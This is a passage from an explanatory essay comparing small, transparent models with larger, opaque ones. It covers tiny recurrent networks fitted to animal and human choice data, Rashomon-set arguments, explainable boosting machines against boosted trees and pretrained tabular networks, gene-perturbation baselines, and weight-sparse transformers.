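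A Bayesian model instead tracks the probability that option A is currently better. If this probability starts at 50 percent, a reward from A raises it to 70 percent, and a failure of A lowers it to 30 percent. A reward from B also lowers it to 30 percent, so a failure of A and a success of B count as the same evidence. Ji-An and colleagues fitted more than 30 classical models, including some that gradually decay the values of unchosen options, tend to repeat earlier choices, or plan ahead through the two stages.

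Their networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs), and each unit holds one state variable, h. After every trial, a one-unit network combines h with the latest choice, state and reward, written together as x:

g = σ(w₁x + u₁h + b₁)

z = σ(w₂x + u₂h + b₂)

n = tanh(w₃x + b₃ + g × (u₃h + b₄))

new h = (1 − z) × n + z × h

The w's, u's and b's are trainable parameters. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The number n is a proposed new state, z sets how much of the old state to keep, and g sets how much the old state affects the proposal.

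The last line has the same form as the classical rule, which we can rewrite as new Q = α × reward + (1 − α) × Q. But α is fixed, while z and n can depend on what just happened and on the current state, so a GRU can learn quickly in some situations and slowly in others.

The one-unit networks fitted to animal data had a separate set of nine weights for each combination of choice, state and reward. Reversal learning has four combinations and the two-stage task has eight, so the network needs 36 or 72 weights, plus a few to turn h into choice probabilities. Networks with one or two units had roughly 40 to 80 parameters. They are tiny for neural networks, but they have many more parameters than the classical models they beat.

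### Results by species

Psychologists often compare models of different sizes by taking each model's fit to the training trials and subtracting a penalty based on its number of parameters, but that number is a poor guide to a neural network's complexity. Ji-An and colleagues used nested cross-validation instead. They split each animal's trials into ten parts and set one aside for testing. They trained the model on eight of the other nine and used the ninth to help choose settings such as the strength of regularisation. Each of the nine parts took a turn in that role, which produced nine candidate models, and the researchers tested the best one on the part they had set aside. They ran this procedure ten times, with a different test part each time.

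| Game | Subjects | Trials per subject | Units in the best networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | about 7,750 | 2 |
| Two-stage task | 4 rats | about 8,500 | 2 (not significantly worse than the best) |
| Two-stage task with swapped transitions | 17 mice | about 13,500 | 4 |
| Reversal learning, three options | 1,010 people | 160 | 5 to 20 |
| Drifting payoffs, four options | 918 people | 150 | 5 to 20 |
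| Two-stage task, two choices | 1,961 people | 200 | 5 to 20 |

Ten mice also played each of the first two games. In every animal dataset, the best network predicted choices better than every classical model, and a network with a given number of units beat every classical model with the same number of state variables. The authors acknowledge that some improvements were modest.

In people, networks with two to four units also beat classical models with as many state variables, but larger networks did better still. The researchers attribute this to harder games and richer human thinking. Their method may also have contributed, because the small networks modeling people were trained to copy a 20-unit network. One to four units were therefore enough to match larger networks only for the animals.

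### How many numbers summarise the past?

If each past reward affects an animal's next choice 0.7 times as much as the reward after it, one number is enough to summarise the rewards from an option, even after a thousand trials. A model can update this number after each trial by multiplying it by 0.7 and adding the latest reward. If some effects of a reward fade quickly and others slowly, two numbers are enough.

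*On the dimensionality of behavior* (Bialek, 2022) makes this idea precise by defining dimensionality as the number of features of the past needed to predict future behaviour as well as possible. Ji-An and colleagues estimate it by adding units until the predictions stop improving significantly. Most animals had a dimensionality of one or two in the first two games, and between one and four in the third. On this reading, larger networks do no better because there is no more useful information for their extra units to store. The second premise of the argument in the first section would then be false, because the larger network's approximation error is no lower.

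Small networks could also match larger ones because there is too little data. For some animals, predictions got worse as units were added, which the authors attribute to too little data for the more flexible networks. A significance test on ten test parts can also miss a small improvement. Bialek warns that failing to detect more dimensions in a finite sample is not evidence that there are only a few. If the influence of the past fades as a power of time, the number of features needed keeps growing as the observation period lengthens. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss variables that change very slowly.

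Simulations partly support this interpretation. When classical models generated the choices, the best network had as many state variables as the model that generated them and predicted them equally well. The method therefore works when behaviour is that simple, but the simulations don't rule out weak or slow influences on real animals' choices.

The number of state variables also means little without some limit on how a model uses them. A single real number could store an animal's entire history in its digits, much as the very deep networks described earlier store many values in one weight. GRUs are too smooth to do this well, so the estimates apply to models roughly like GRUs. The number of units can also far exceed the dimensionality. The researchers trained a 48-unit network to earn rewards in the two-stage task, and it behaved almost like a Bayesian model with one state variable.

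### How much data the tiny networks need

The tiny networks keep improving with more data after the classical models have stopped, but the classical models predict better when data is scarce. The ranking of logistic regression and decision trees in the last section also reversed with the amount of data. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, depending on the dataset, to overtake the classical models. Animal experiments often supply that many trials, but the human games had at most 200.

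To get around this, Ji-An and colleagues used distillation, as Google did with Gemma 2. They first trained a 20-unit teacher network on all the subjects, with an extra input that identified the subject, and then trained a tiny student network on the teacher's choice probabilities for one subject. These probabilities are much less noisy than the subject's actual choices.

They tested how much data this saves on one representative mouse in the third game. The student needed 350 of the mouse's trials to beat the best classical model, while a tiny network trained on that mouse alone needed 3,000. But the teacher had learned from nearly 200,000 trials by the other 16 mice, so the method reduces the data needed from each subject, not the total. The student also trained on mirrored copies of the mouse's trials, which quadrupled its training set, so the teacher may not account for the whole saving.

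### Reading a one-unit network

In a one-unit network, the current preference between two options, A and B, captures everything the network holds in memory. We can measure this preference as L, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. L is zero when the two options are equally likely, and about 1.1 when A has a 75 percent chance of being chosen.

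To read the network, plot the change in L after a trial against the value of L before it, with a separate curve for each kind of trial, such as "chose A, got a reward". The simplest classical model gives straight lines:

change in L = α × (L* − L).

Here L* is the preference that would result from repeating the same kind of trial indefinitely. If α is 0.3 and L* is 2, the trial moves an indifferent animal (L = 0) by 0.6, an animal at L = 1 by 0.3, and an animal at L = 2 not at all. The slope of the line therefore shows the learning rate, and the line crosses zero at L*.

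One monkey's preference moved towards indifference after failures and changed a lot after a reward from the less preferred option. Both are signs of the classical value-updating model rather than a Bayesian one, in which a failure counts in favour of the other option and a surprising reward has little effect on a strong belief. But the monkey's curves were not straight, so its learning rate depended on its current preference, which was not true of any classical model in the comparison.

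In the two-stage task, the plots for several rats and mice showed that a reward after a rare transition pushed the animal towards indifference between the two options. Ji-An and colleagues found no earlier report of this effect. A similar but weaker effect appeared in the third game. Animals that showed the effect more strongly tended to do better at the task (correlation of 0.62).

A two-unit network needs a two-dimensional plot, with arrows showing how each kind of trial moves the state. In a monkey's two-unit network, the value of an option that had just failed drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero. The researchers added this rule to a classical model with four parameters, which then predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network. Knowing the right form let them drop most of the network's parameters, just as it let the one-parameter model cx² do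 better than the line and the quadratic in the first section.

The authors expect behaviour in games this simple to be low-dimensional, and they note that the GRU's update equation limits which patterns a very small network can produce. More complex behaviour may need a different design, such as the one in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023), which penalises a larger network for carrying more information than it needs from one trial to the next.

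### Do people need more memory?

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few state variables are enough to predict people's choices. In their experiment, 862 people made 617,871 choices among four options with drifting payoffs. The researchers started with the best classical model they could find, which had six parameters, and replaced its parts with neural networks one step at a time. They trained each model on 80 percent of the participants and tested it on others.

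| Model | What it carries from trial to trial | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL, the classical model | one value per option | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | one value per option, with any update rule | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | four values and four tendencies to repeat a choice, which can affect one another's updates | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | a separate memory of many hidden units, plus the values | 68.3% |
| Vanilla RNN | many hidden units, with no imposed structure | 68.3% |

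The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the choices a person made, so guessing scores 25 percent.

RL-ANN could learn any rule for updating an option's value from the latest reward and the old value, but it learned nearly the same linear rule as the classical model. The classical model therefore failed because one value per option leaves out too much of the past, not because its equation was too simple.

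The classical model doesn't capture how people respond to rising and falling payments. Suppose an option has just paid 60 points. The model uses a running average, which is higher if the previous payment was 80 than if it was 40, so it is more likely to stay with the option after a fall. People were more likely to stay after a rise, as if they expected it to continue. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN reproduced this pattern, but RL-ANN did not.

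Memory-ANN is also partly interpretable. It turns each reward into a new value for the chosen option without using the old value, and its memory adjusts how steeply the value rises with the reward. The main component of this memory also predicted how quickly people responded, although the training data did not include response times.

These results are compatible with the success of tiny networks, because Context-ANN carries only eight numbers between trials, yet it closed about 60 percent of the gap between RL-ANN and the unrestricted network. Units in a GRU can also affect one another, which may be why tiny networks beat classical models with the same number of state variables. The remaining gap suggests that modeling people's choices takes more than eight numbers, in line with the 5 to 20 units that Ji-An and colleagues found for the same kind of game. Eckstein and colleagues tried only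 16, 32 and 64 hidden units, so their experiment can't show the smallest memory that would be enough.

### Differences between people

A network fitted to many people may also have an advantage because it can infer from someone's earlier choices what kind of player they are. Eckstein and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation for their main results, but accept that it may have contributed.

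It seems to matter in another game, the Horizon Task, in which people choose between two slot machines after four practice plays. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared several networks with a three-parameter logistic formula on data from 1,392 people. When the networks didn't know who was playing, they were about as accurate as the formula, averaging 81.1 percent on short games and 73.1 percent on long ones, compared with 80.7 and 73.2 percent for the formula.

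Including each player's identity in the input gave the networks an advantage. On the same measure as in the table above, a two-unit GRU scored 62 percent, compared with 58 percent for the formula and 65 percent for the best network. The two-unit network captured a little over half of the available improvement in loss. Only its memory was small, because the input that identified each person required more than a thousand weights by itself. All the networks also predicted choices less well in long games, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that people choose more randomly when they have time to explore. They acknowledge that unmeasured influences, such as attention or boredom, could produce the same pattern.

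### One model for many experiments

A model that predicts behaviour in many different experiments needs much more capacity than one fitted to a single game. Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters, learned from 160 experiments. CORE, the model in Binz and Schulz's *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), has only 452,608 parameters, but it predicted unseen people's choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Centaur was fine-tuned on an earlier collection of experiments.

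CORE is small compared with Centaur, but it has a large memory. Each of its six layers has four memory grids of 32 × 32 numbers, for a total of 24,576 state variables. When Binz and Schulz cut the model to a single layer, it reproduced only 22 of 67 known behavioural effects, compared with 50 for the full model. They describe CORE's principles as interpretable, but not its computations.

Ordinary language models much smaller than Centaur can also match it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports fine-tuning 14 models with low-rank adapters. With rank-4 adapters, a model needed 8 billion parameters to predict new participants' choices as well as a reproduction of Centaur did, but with rank-32 adapters, 0.6 billion were enough.

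## When do transparent models match the best opaque ones on real data?

Tiny networks matched larger ones in simple games, where choices were noisy and a few numbers summarised the past. Hospitals, banks and courts have messier records, usually tables with a row for each case and a column for each input. They also have more reason to want a transparent model, because a doctor or judge may need to check how it produced a score. The usual alternatives are opaque models such as boosted trees, which add up the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. In this section, a model's capacity means the range of functions it can represent.

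### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

The theoretical case for transparent models starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same table about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. The Rashomon set of a class contains every model f with

training loss of f ≤ lowest training loss in the class + θ,

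where θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set. If 50 out of 1,000 possible decision trees come within one percentage point of the best tree's error, the ratio at that margin is 5 percent.

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Their argument also requires the simple models to be spread throughout the larger class, so that every model in it has a simple one nearby.

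A risk score with two weights, each between −1 and 1, would be easier to use if both weights were multiples of one half. There are 25 such simple scores, and every point in the square of possible weights is within 0.354 of one of them. A disc of that radius covers only about 10 percent of the square. If the Rashomon set contains such a disc, the simple score nearest the disc's centre is also in the set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best score.

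A large ratio doesn't by itself guarantee that the Rashomon set contains a simple score. If the set consists of all the scores whose first weight is between 0.05 and 0.45, it covers 20 percent of the square but contains none of the 25 simple scores.

When the argument works, the larger class may still have a lower approximation error, but only by about the margin θ, so more data could give it only a small lead. The argument doesn't cover models outside the larger class. For example, a simple score can match the best weighted sum of two inputs and still perform worse than boosted trees.

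Measuring a Rashomon set is hard, so Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier check. If several standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a transparent model is more likely to succeed. They also fitted decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree to 52 public datasets. In all 52, enlarging the class of models lowered the training error at first, but after a certain point the error barely changed and the Rashomon ratio fell. The class at that turning point was often a good choice for predicting new cases.

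### From noisy labels to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the large number of nearly equally good models to noise in the outcome. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether they find a job.

1. Noise makes a model's losses vary more from case to case.
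2. More variable losses widen the gap between training error and test error.
3. The analyst notices the gap by testing on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is nearly as good as its best member, so an even simpler model may be among them.

If a yes/no classifier is wrong on 10 percent of cases and random mistakes then flip 20 percent of the labels, its error rate rises to 26 percent. In general, an error rate of e becomes e + ρ(1 − 2e) when a share ρ of the labels is flipped at random. The loss on each case is 0 or 1, so its variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate. In this example, the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.

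For the second step, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, test error exceeds training error by at most

(2/3n) × ln(M/δ) + √[(2 × variance/n) × ln(M/δ)],

where n is the number of examples and M the number of models that are truly nearly best. With 1,000 examples, 1,100 such models and δ = 0.05, the flipped labels raise this limit from 4.9 to 6.9 percentage points, even if M stays the same.

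The evidence for the other steps is mainly experimental. On four real datasets, adding label noise widened the gap between training and held-out error, and cross-validation then chose shallower decision trees. On 19 datasets, simpler model classes had higher Rashomon ratios. Semenova and colleagues also proved that shallower decision trees have higher ratios under some further assumptions, by showing that the number of poor trees grows exponentially faster with depth than the number of good ones.

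Noise also makes models look more alike than they are. A second classifier that is wrong on 14 percent of the original cases is 4 percentage points worse than the first. After the flips, its error rate is 28.4 percent, only 2.4 points worse. If the flips are clerical errors, the second classifier is still 4 points worse at predicting what really happened.

The proofs cover labels that flip at random with a probability below one half, as well as noise that varies between cases or is concentrated near the class boundary. But the argument is about a dataset of fixed size. The gap between training and test error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so with more data, cross-validation would choose deeper trees again. Noise therefore delays the larger model's advantage, as it did for the straight line and the quadratic. An analyst could also respond to a wide gap by regularising an opaque model more strongly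 instead of choosing a transparent one.

Rudin has acknowledged that problems with little noise may behave differently. For example, the object in a clear photograph is rarely in doubt, so label noise is not a reason to prefer a simple image classifier.

### Adding up curves

Among transparent models for tables, additive models are the strongest general-purpose choice. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up their values:

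score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

In linear regression, every curve is a straight line. For a yes/no outcome, the score is usually the log-odds. Suppose a disease model has a constant of −3, and its curves add 1.2 for an age of 70 and 0.5 for a body mass index of 32. The score is −1.3, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^1.3), or about 21 percent. Without the 0.5 for body mass index, the probability would be 14 percent.

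The explainable boosting machine (EBM) from the first section starts with a flat curve for each input. It fits a small decision tree to the current errors using age alone, then adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the age curve. It repeats this for each input in turn, cycling through them all many times. Ordinary boosted trees can use several inputs in the same tree, which lets them represent combinations of inputs but makes them much harder to read.

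Separate curves can't represent the first section's example, in which a high body mass index is dangerous only in older patients. Suppose the four groups are equally common, and risk is 1 for patients who are both old and heavy and 0 for everyone else. The best additive model predicts 0.75 for the old and heavy group, 0.25 for the groups with one risk factor, and −0.25 for the rest. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the approximation error is 0.0625, a third of the outcome's variance. An EBM can remove this error by adding a term for the pair, f(age, body mass index), which a person can read as a coloured grid. Pair terms still can't represent a pattern that depends on three inputs at once.

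### Transparent models against one another

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 12 transparent modeling methods on 216 real datasets. They used nine for regression, where the outcome is a number, and seven for yes/no classification. They report 16 methods because they count the four used for both tasks twice.

On the 137 regression datasets, the methods formed a clear ranking, with EBMs first. The next group included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and an additive model whose curves are neural networks. Linear models, single decision trees and nearest-neighbour predictions were in the bottom group. When one input was strongly correlated with the outcome, all the methods performed about equally well.

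Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets, but its relative performance fell on larger ones, and more search time didn't help. Its formulas stayed short even with plenty of data. Billa and colleagues suspect that its selection rule penalised length too heavily for the formulas to capture finer patterns. This looks like the capacity limit from the first section, although here it came from the analyst's preference for short formulas.

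On the 79 classification datasets, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes usually did badly, but the other methods had no stable order. The best method varied by dataset, and measurable properties such as size or class balance didn't predict which it would be. The best and worst methods still differed noticeably on individual datasets, which weakens the evidence these results give for large Rashomon sets.

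More readable models sometimes took longer to train. One method searches for the best small decision tree instead of building a tree one split at a time. It produced much smaller trees with only slightly lower accuracy, but took about 100 times as long to train.

The study included no opaque models, so it shows which transparent model to try first, but not how much accuracy it might cost.

### EBMs against boosted trees and neural networks

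For a comparison with opaque models, we can use a public leaderboard. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and set up a benchmark that they keep updating as new models appear. It rates models much as chess federations rate players. A model's expected chance of beating another on a dataset is

1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the other model's rating minus its own. A model rated 400 points higher should win about 91 percent of the time.

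The ratings below come from TabArena's leaderboard files, in Lennart Purucker's *New LBs*. Each model has tuned settings, and its predictions are averaged over several versions of the model. The last column is the share of a model's error that switching to the best method on each dataset would remove, averaged across datasets.

| Model | Rating | EBM's expected win rate against it | Error the best method would remove |
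|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabPFN-2.5, a pretrained network | 1622 | 12% | 5% |
| RealMLP, a network trained from scratch | 1532 | 19% | 9% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1446 | 28% | 12% |
| EBM | 1280 | | 15% |
| Random forest | 1179 | 64% | 18% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 968 | 86% | 31% |

An EBM should do worse than LightGBM on almost three-quarters of datasets, but usually not by much. On a dataset where the averages in the last column applied exactly, the EBM's error would be about 4 percent higher than LightGBM's and about 12 percent higher than the pretrained network's. A linear model's error would be about 23 percent higher than the EBM's.

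Much of LightGBM's lead over EBMs comes from tuning and averaging, which add 257 points to LightGBM's rating but only 73 to the EBM's. With default settings, the EBM (1207) is practically level with LightGBM (1189) and XGBoost (1218), another popular boosted-tree program. An analyst who compares untuned models could therefore find no loss of performance from transparency, unless the comparison includes CatBoost, a third boosted-tree program, which rates 1376 without tuning.

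Dataset size also matters. The leaderboard has separate ratings for 36 smaller datasets, with roughly 10,000 examples or fewer, and 15 larger ones.

| EBM's expected win rate against | Smaller datasets | Larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 84% | 90% |
| LightGBM | 31% | 18% |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | 12% | 12% |

The first two rows fit the argument about capacity. EBMs lead linear models by more on the larger datasets than on the smaller ones, and boosted trees lead EBMs by more. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two groups contain different datasets and the ratings on the larger datasets are uncertain by more than 100 points.

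The last row doesn't fit. If small datasets favour simple models, the EBM should do better against the pretrained network there, but it doesn't.

### What pretraining changes

TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the developers trained its second version on about 100 million artificial datasets. An analyst gives it the whole training table for a new task and the rows to predict, and it returns the predictions. Its weights don't change in this mode, so it has no parameters trained for the new task.

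Pretraining reduces estimation error because the network has already learned which patterns are likely, but the benefit shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose a slope estimated from 20 examples has an error variance of 1, and slopes in similar problems average zero with a variance of 1. Optimally combining the estimate with this background knowledge halves the error variance to 0.5. With 200 examples, the estimate alone has an error variance of 0.1, and the same knowledge lowers it to 0.091, a reduction of about 9%.

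A pretrained network can have low estimation error on small tables without restricting its predictions to a straight line or a sum of curves. Simple models once seemed the safest choice for such tables because they have few parameters to estimate. In Codesota's June 2026 copy of the TabArena leaderboard, the newer TabPFN-3 had a rating of 1673 and the EBM 1272, which gives the EBM a 9 percent chance of beating it on any one dataset. On the smaller datasets, TabPFN-3 rated 253 points above LightGBM, the best boosted-tree model there.

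Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* (October 2026) tested 13 models on 19 datasets with 435 to 48,800 rows. Each score below is the average chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Mixed tables contain both numbers and categories, such as job titles.

| Rows and type of table | Logistic regression | Best boosted trees | TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
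| Up to 1,000, numbers only | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| Up to 1,000, mixed | 77.5 | 91.8 | 93.4 |
| 1,000 to 10,000, numbers only | 89.1 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000, mixed | 82.0 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| Over 10,000, numbers only | 82.7 | 97.0 | 99.6 |
| Over 10,000, mixed | 85.0 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

On the smallest numerical tables, logistic regression did as well as boosted trees and came within a point of TabPFN-3.5. On small mixed tables it was far behind, so small size alone doesn't make a linear model competitive. The 17-point gap on large numerical tables comes from a single electricity dataset.

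Logistic regression also did well on one large dataset about employees' requests for access to computer systems. It scored 86.3, ahead of all the boosted trees and TabPFN-3, though a newer pretrained model called LimiX-2 scored 89.8. One input had 7,518 possible categories, and logistic regression could give each its own weight.

All the models in this test used default settings, which favours pretrained networks because they need little tuning. Kalelioğlu notes that tuned boosted trees would do better. The test also left out EBMs, so it doesn't show how the strongest transparent models compare with the latest pretrained ones.

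### Predicting for new groups and later dates

TabArena splits each dataset at random, which suits some uses better than others. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people using the same card transaction records. One wants to find past frauds that nobody noticed, so a random split is appropriate. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, and should test only on transactions later than the training data. In other cases, the new examples come from a different group, such as a hospital that contributed no training data.

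*Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets of all three kinds. Pretrained networks were clearly better than the other models on half the datasets, and matched the best of them on another 20 percent. They did best on small tables with random splits. In a statistical analysis that considered size, type of split and kinds of input together, they ranked significantly worse only when there were more than 100,000 training rows or when they had to predict for new groups. Predicting later dates made no significant difference after accounting for size.

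This doesn't conflict with Kalelioğlu's finding that pretrained networks led on large tables, because the largest table in that test had fewer than 50,000 rows. The result for new groups also needs some caution. The benchmark's standard way of preparing grouped data hurt one of the TabPFN versions, which improved substantially without it. (Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, so they had no obvious reason to make TabPFN look bad.)

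Where pretrained networks did worse, the best models were boosted trees and neural networks trained from scratch, both of which are also opaque. The comparison included linear models but not EBMs.

Random splits can also mislead people choosing a model. On two grouped datasets, using random splits instead of grouped ones changed the ranking of the models considerably. A random split puts patients from the same hospital in both the training and test data, so a flexible model can score better by learning that hospital's peculiarities.

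Billa and colleagues tested transparent models on a different kind of change between training and test data. For regression, they left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of training and tested the models on that quarter, as if a model trained on cheaper houses had to price the most expensive ones. EBMs, symbolic regression and the additive neural networks still performed best. Decision trees and polynomials slipped compared with the other models, while linear models with a penalty on large weights held up relatively well.

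### Predicting what happens when genes change

Biologists can switch individual genes on or off in cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Testing every combination would take too long, so several groups have trained deep networks to predict the results. In a 2025 paper in Nature Methods, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven of these networks with deliberately simple baselines. Five of the seven were foundation models, pretrained on large collections of single-cell data.

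The first test used an experiment that activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. One baseline added the two measured single-gene effects. If activating one gene raises the log activity of a third gene by 0.5, and activating another raises it by 0.3, the baseline predicts a rise of 0.8 for the pair. The baseline used no data on pairs, yet every network had a larger error.

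The additive rule can't predict interactions, in which two genes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects. This should have given the networks an advantage, but they found interactions no better than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells.

In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that no training experiment had changed. None of the networks consistently beat a linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average effect seen in training. The linear model gained little from pretraining on ordinary cell data and more from pretraining on another gene-changing experiment. Pretraining seems to reduce estimation error only when the earlier data resembles the new task. TabPFN's artificial tables evidently resemble many real ones closely enough for pretraining to help.

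Later in 2025, Henry Miller, Gabriel Mejia and colleagues replied that the problem was the choice of error measure. Most genes barely respond to any one change, so an error averaged over thousands of genes may hardly distinguish an excellent prediction from one that just gives the average effect. On measures that did distinguish them, deep networks beat uninformative baselines such as the average. This objection is serious for the second test but less damaging to the first, because adding two measured effects is an informative prediction.

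In 2025, the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation, also reported that its newer model, State, outperformed simple baselines after training on more than 100 million cells from gene-changing and drug experiments. But State mainly predicts how a known change will affect a different type of cell, which is not the task in either test, so its success doesn't overturn the original results. It does suggest that the networks in that comparison may have lacked suitable data rather than capacity.

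### What the matches have in common

Transparent models come close to opaque ones when their form suits the task. For example, the combined effect of two genes is mostly the sum of their separate effects, and the same is true of many inputs in medical or financial tables. A transparent model that sums the effects of its inputs therefore has a small approximation error on these tasks, and a more flexible model can improve on it only slightly.

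A transparent model that misses a real pattern can still match an opaque one when the data are too noisy or too few for a flexible model to learn that pattern. Such a match may disappear as the dataset grows, and sooner if the opaque model has already learned from similar data, as the pretrained networks show. A match may also depend on how carefully each model was tuned, or on an error measure that gives good and mediocre predictions similar scores.

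An analyst can check whether an EBM is missing patterns by training boosted trees to predict its errors on cases that neither model has seen. If the trees succeed, the EBM is missing a pattern, and inspecting the trees may show which inputs to combine in a new pair term. If they fail, the additive form may be adequate, or there may be too little data to reveal what it misses. Repeating the check with larger training sets can help distinguish these two cases, since a real pattern should become easier to predict with more data.

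## Does a transparent model have to be small?

An explainable boosting machine can contain thousands of numbers and still be easy to read. Suppose such a model scores patients on 30 inputs, with a curve of 256 values for each input and a 32 × 32 grid of values for each of ten pairs of inputs. The curves and grids contain 17,920 values in total, but each patient's score is the sum of a constant and only 40 of those values, one from each curve and grid. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that readable models tend to combine many inputs at once only when doing so substantially improves their predictions.

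ARC's 432-parameter network is far smaller and much harder to read. Each of its 16 units can affect every unit at the next step. ARC's researchers worked out roughly what five of the units compute. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. These five units have few strong connections, while most of the other 11 have many. The researchers then extended the same idea to build a larger network by hand, which is easier to understand than the trained one. It has 22 units, with room for 726 weights, and is right 99 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained network.

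ARC's standard for understanding a network is demanding, though. The intermediate target Hilton (2026) proposes in *Miniature mathematical mysteries* is to estimate a network's loss by reasoning from its weights, at least as accurately as one could by testing it on examples with the same amount of compute. Someone who only wants to know how a network handles one task can use a weaker standard.

### Training a network with mostly zero weights

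Training could limit each unit in a network to a few connections, which might make the network easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI with small transformers that predict Python code.

In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. A neuron with few connections can't help represent as many concepts.

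Training starts with a dense network. After each update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough, so all the weights count as trainable parameters, although the finished model uses only a few of them.

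One part of the model stays dense, a table that scores each possible next token using only the current one. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. Gao and colleagues left it dense because each entry has a simple meaning, and because the sparse weights then don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

### Measuring readability by circuit size

To measure how readable a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that could still do the task.

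A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The search gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches while the model's weights stay fixed. It penalises task errors and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent. The model's score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in each of the 20 circuits, and a lower score counts as more readable.

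The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, then compares the average with a threshold. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone.

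### What happens as the weights thin out

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had a similar pretraining loss. At any given level of task performance, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's.

Part of this difference may come from measuring circuit size in edges. The search removes nodes, not individual edges, so if ten nodes feed into ten others in a dense model, all 100 weights between them count, even if most hardly matter. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports a replication on three English-language tasks that counted nodes instead. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but on the third only some of them did, and the reduction was smaller.

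In a model of fixed total size, fewer nonzero weights make the circuits smaller but raise the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and also lowers the loss. A model with 1 million nonzero weights and 10,000 neurons has about 100 of these weights per neuron. With 40,000 neurons, it has about 25 per neuron, and more concepts can have their own neuron. So these models become more readable as their total size grows.

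More training data lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it didn't improve the trade-off between loss and circuit size.

### Which parameters count towards capacity?

In this section, a model's capacity means the number of bits it can store. A zero weight stores no value, but reproducing the model also requires knowing which weights are nonzero. Specifying one position out of a billion takes about 30 bits. Specifying a million of them takes only 11.4 bits each, because their order doesn't matter. The table shows how this figure changes for a model with 1 million nonzero weights of 16 bits each.

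| Total weights | Share nonzero | Bits per nonzero weight, position only | Position and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 0 | 16.0 |
| 10 million | 10% | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| 100 million | 1% | 8.1 | 24.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 11.4 | 27.4 |

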